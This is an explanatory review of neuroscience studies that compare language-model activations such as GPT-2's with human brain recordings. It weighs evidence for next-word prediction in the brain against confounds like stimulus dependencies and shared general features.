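Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. The largest version of GPT-2 did best overall. It came close to the noise ceiling on two datasets in which people read sentences or short passages, and reached 32% of the ceiling on a third in which they listened to stories. The ceilings were low, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.32.

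Models that predicted the next word better also tended to match brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44. Scores on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, showed no such relationship. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language.

One of their own controls complicates that conclusion. The same GPT-2 with random, untrained parameters still reached about 51% of the ceiling on average. Random word vectors of the same size scored below 15%, so the untrained network's score was not just a result of having many numbers to fit. It may have scored well because even an untrained network blends each word's vector with those of earlier words. Learning to predict can't explain that part of the fit, because the network had not yet learned anything.

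A brain that predicts words should show signs of a word before the person hears it. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) looked for such signs in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, using ECoG recordings from nine people with epilepsy who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They gave each word a fixed vector and used it to predict brain activity before and after the word began. The predictions were better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word.

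They also looked at words that GPT-2 predicted wrongly. After "our story begins deep in the", for example, GPT-2's top prediction was "ocean", but the podcast continued with "rainforest". In such cases, brain activity matched the predicted word before the next word was spoken, and the actual word afterwards.

People can predict some words when asked. Another 50 people tried to guess each next word in the podcast's transcript and were right 28% of the time on average. Always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. The brain recordings were meant to show whether people also predict words when they are only listening.

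Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, tested for predictions beyond the next word, using fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories. They first predicted brain activity from GPT-2's activations for the current word, then added its activations for a window of seven later words. This improved the fit by 23% on average. The improvement was greatest when the window ended eight words ahead, or about three seconds later. Caucheteux and colleagues concluded that the brain makes long-range predictions, and that frontal areas predict further ahead than temporal ones.

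### Prediction as a way to learn features

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, suggest instead that models may match brain activity because both represent the same features of language. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn about grammar, the topic of a text and which person a pronoun refers to. This information is useful for many other tasks, and the brain may represent it to understand a sentence. If so, a model that learned the same features in another way should also fit the brain well.

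They tested this with 97 representations of language, taken from language models, translation models, word vectors and systems that label parts of speech or names. The brain data came from five people who listened to about five hours of podcasts during fMRI scans. The researchers measured how well each representation fitted the brain data and how well it predicted the next word.

They also measured how well each representation transferred to the others. They compressed ordinary word vectors into 20 numbers, chosen to predict one representation, and tested how well those numbers predicted each of the other 96. A representation scored well if the information needed to predict it also helped predict many others.

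| Property of a representation | Correlation with its fit to the brain |
|---|---|
| Predicts the next word | 0.847 |
| Transfers to other representations in general | 0.864 |
| Transfers to an English-to-German translation model | 0.780 |

The first two correlations do not differ significantly, so they can't show which property explains the fit. The third shows why such correlations are poor evidence of what the brain is trying to do. The same reasoning would suggest that the brain processes English to translate it into German, which none of the five people spoke fluently.

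This may be consistent with Schrimpf and colleagues' finding that models with higher GLUE scores did not fit the brain better. GLUE measures success on a particular set of judgements about sentences, whereas Antonello and Huth measured how much useful information a representation shares with many others. A representation could be general in their sense without leading to high GLUE scores.

Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. The last of its 12 layers was best for predicting the next word, but the ninth fitted the brain best. The last layer might still have explained activity in some areas that the ninth could not, so they calculated:

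unique contribution of layer 12 = variance explained by both layers − variance explained by layer 9

The information that GPT-2's last three layers add after the ninth did not significantly improve the fit to brain activity anywhere in the cortex. This counts against the idea that the brain represents its predictions in a form similar to GPT-2's final layer. It is weaker evidence against prediction in general, because information about the next word builds up through the layers and the ninth already contains much of it.

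The brain might also predict meanings instead of particular words, or learn by predicting without representing each prediction in a way that fMRI can detect. Antonello and Huth accept these possibilities, but argue that supporters of prediction need to say what evidence would prove them wrong. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and corrects itself when it is wrong. Antonello and Huth argue that models would probably fit brain activity well even if this theory were false, but they don't claim to have refuted it.

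### Signals before a word

Goldstein and colleagues' evidence depends on timing, so a general similarity between models and brains doesn't explain it. But the regression can seem to detect a word in brain activity before the listener hears it, even if the listener expects nothing. Suppose a story often mentions Sherlock Holmes. Just before "Holmes" begins, the listener's brain is responding to "Sherlock". A regression given the vector for "Holmes" can learn to predict this earlier response, because "Sherlock" so often comes first.

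Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, showed that this is a real problem. They first found the same early signals in MEG recordings. They then replaced the brain recordings with fixed vectors for the words in the story and with measurements of the sound, neither of which can predict anything. The regression still did better than chance before a word began, and it did better for predictable words than for unpredictable ones. They got the same results with the podcast Goldstein and colleagues had used.

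Goldstein and colleagues had tried to rule out this explanation by removing repeated word pairs and, separately, by removing the information that a word's vector shared with the previous word's vector. Schönmann and colleagues found that neither correction eliminated the effect in the sound. Even if researchers remove everything in the vector for "Holmes" that "Sherlock" predicts, the remainder still identifies "Holmes", so the regression can relearn which sounds usually come before it.

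The result with "ocean" and "rainforest" seems open to the same objection. GPT-2 chose "ocean" from words the listener had just heard, so the vector for "ocean" carries information about those words whether or not the listener expected "ocean". Later words also tend to share a topic with the current one, which could explain some of the improvement that Caucheteux and colleagues found. In the commentary *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, Antonello (2026) calls apparent prediction that arises this way a "mirage" and recommends experiments that test causes directly.

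In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2025) asked whether the early signal resembles the brain's later response to the word. They used about ten hours of MEG recordings from each of three people, and the ECoG recordings from Goldstein and colleagues' podcast study. If the brain activates its representation of "pony" before the word arrives, a regression fitted to activity after "pony" should also work on activity before it.

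When tested on brain activity from before a word, a regression fitted 300 milliseconds after the word began worked only in a narrow period just before it. This overlap could account for at most about 400 milliseconds of the early signal. The researchers then removed the part of the earlier activity that correlated with the later response. The overlap disappeared, as expected, but most of the early signal remained. This remainder is unlikely to be an early copy of the brain's response to the word.

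The brain could still be predicting, because it might represent an expected word differently from one it has heard. Its representation of a word also kept changing after the word began, so an early signal had no single stable response to match.

Azizpour and colleagues also repeated Caucheteux and colleagues' test with their faster recordings. Adding the next word's vector improved the fit only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began. Words came 230 to 240 milliseconds apart on average, so by then people were usually hearing the next word. Adding the previous word's vector helped immediately. The brain therefore seemed to retain the words it had heard, but it showed no sign of representing the next one in advance. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that the slower fMRI recordings may reflect expectations about the general meaning of a passage rather than about particular words.

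Other evidence that the brain responds to probability doesn't depend on brain signals from before a word is heard. *Neural recordings of continuous speech reveal robust signatures of prediction* reports that surprisal and two measures of uncertainty each helped explain brain activity in people listening to English as a second language. The brain must therefore be sensitive to how likely the input is. But a response to surprisal doesn't establish that the listener predicted a word beforehand, because an unexpected word may also be harder to fit into the sentence once it is heard.

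### Stricter tests of the fit

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, argues that predicting brain activity well is not enough to show that a model resembles the brain. Under Jia's criteria, the model must outperform simple baselines and deliberately unsuitable controls. Its similarity to the brain must also vary across regions in much the same way as one brain's similarity to another. Removing a property from the model's activations must worsen predictions where expected, and the model's fit must approach the level of agreement between brain recordings.

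The controls included activations shifted to the wrong time and random numbers that changed as gradually as the real activations. They matter because two slowly changing signals can correlate even if they are unrelated. The language model beat the simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but none of the 414 met the full standard for prediction, which included beating the best control. None of the 146 final combined results met that standard either.

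These failures don't show that the good fits in earlier studies were false. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation between predicted and actual brain activity, so there were few apparent matches for the controls to rule out. Jia checked that the tests could detect an artificial signal added to the data. In one dataset, recordings from different sessions also matched each other as expected, but in the podcast dataset, recordings from different people did not. The study supports using strict controls more than it supports the conclusion that language models don't resemble brains.

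### Separating difficulty from content

A good overall score can also reflect a mix of different kinds of information. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, separated a sentence's average surprisal from the features that a sparse autoencoder found in Gemma 2 2B. Eight people had listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a high-resolution fMRI scanner. The researchers predicted each voxel's response first from surprisal alone and then from surprisal plus the features.

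The features substantially improved the predictions in voxels that responded to abstract or concrete meanings, but did not improve them significantly in voxels that responded most to difficult sentences. Surprisal alone also predicted activity relatively well in frontal language areas, whereas adding the features helped more in temporal areas. Two other datasets showed the same contrast between the frontal area that gained least from the features and the temporal area that gained most.

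The features also gave some indication of what the voxels responded to. Voxels that preferred abstract sentences tended to respond more to emotions and relationships and less to descriptions of places. The feature for places helped predict 156 of the 160 voxels in this group. Another group, which earlier research could not characterise, responded to sentences about people.

The analysis doesn't fully separate difficulty from content. Some of the most useful features tracked the number of tokens in a sentence, which is higher when the sentence contains rare words. These features probably captured some difficulty that average surprisal missed. An average over a whole sentence also can't show whether the brain anticipated a word or reacted to it.

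Lepori and colleagues used an autoencoder that arranges about 32,000 features from general to specific. The regressions relied disproportionately on the first 128, or 0.4% of the total. This agrees with Antonello and Huth's view that general information explains much of the fit, but the two studies define "general" differently. Lepori and colleagues' general features describe broad patterns within one model, while Antonello and Huth measured transfer between many representations.

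### What the fit says about language models

Like a probe, an encoding model can show that a language model's activations contain certain information, but not that the language model uses that information to choose its next word. Removing a feature from the regression only shows whether the regression's fit depends on it.

The fit suggests that these models represent much more than a list of likely next words. GPT-2 matches brain activity best in a layer before its final prediction, and the Gemma 2 features that fit brain activity concern things like people, places and emotions. We would expect this if models learn to predict by representing what a text is about. The fit doesn't rule out guessing, because a model could represent the subject correctly and still get a particular detail from what such texts usually contain.

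A model that represented the expected word instead of the actual one might still fit brain activity fairly well on ordinary stories. Goldstein and colleagues' recordings are more informative about human listeners, because brain activity after an unexpected word, such as "rainforest", fitted the word they heard and not the one GPT-2 had predicted. A comparable test for models would use passages with unexpected words and check whether activations that encode the actual word fit brain activity better than activations altered to encode the expected one.
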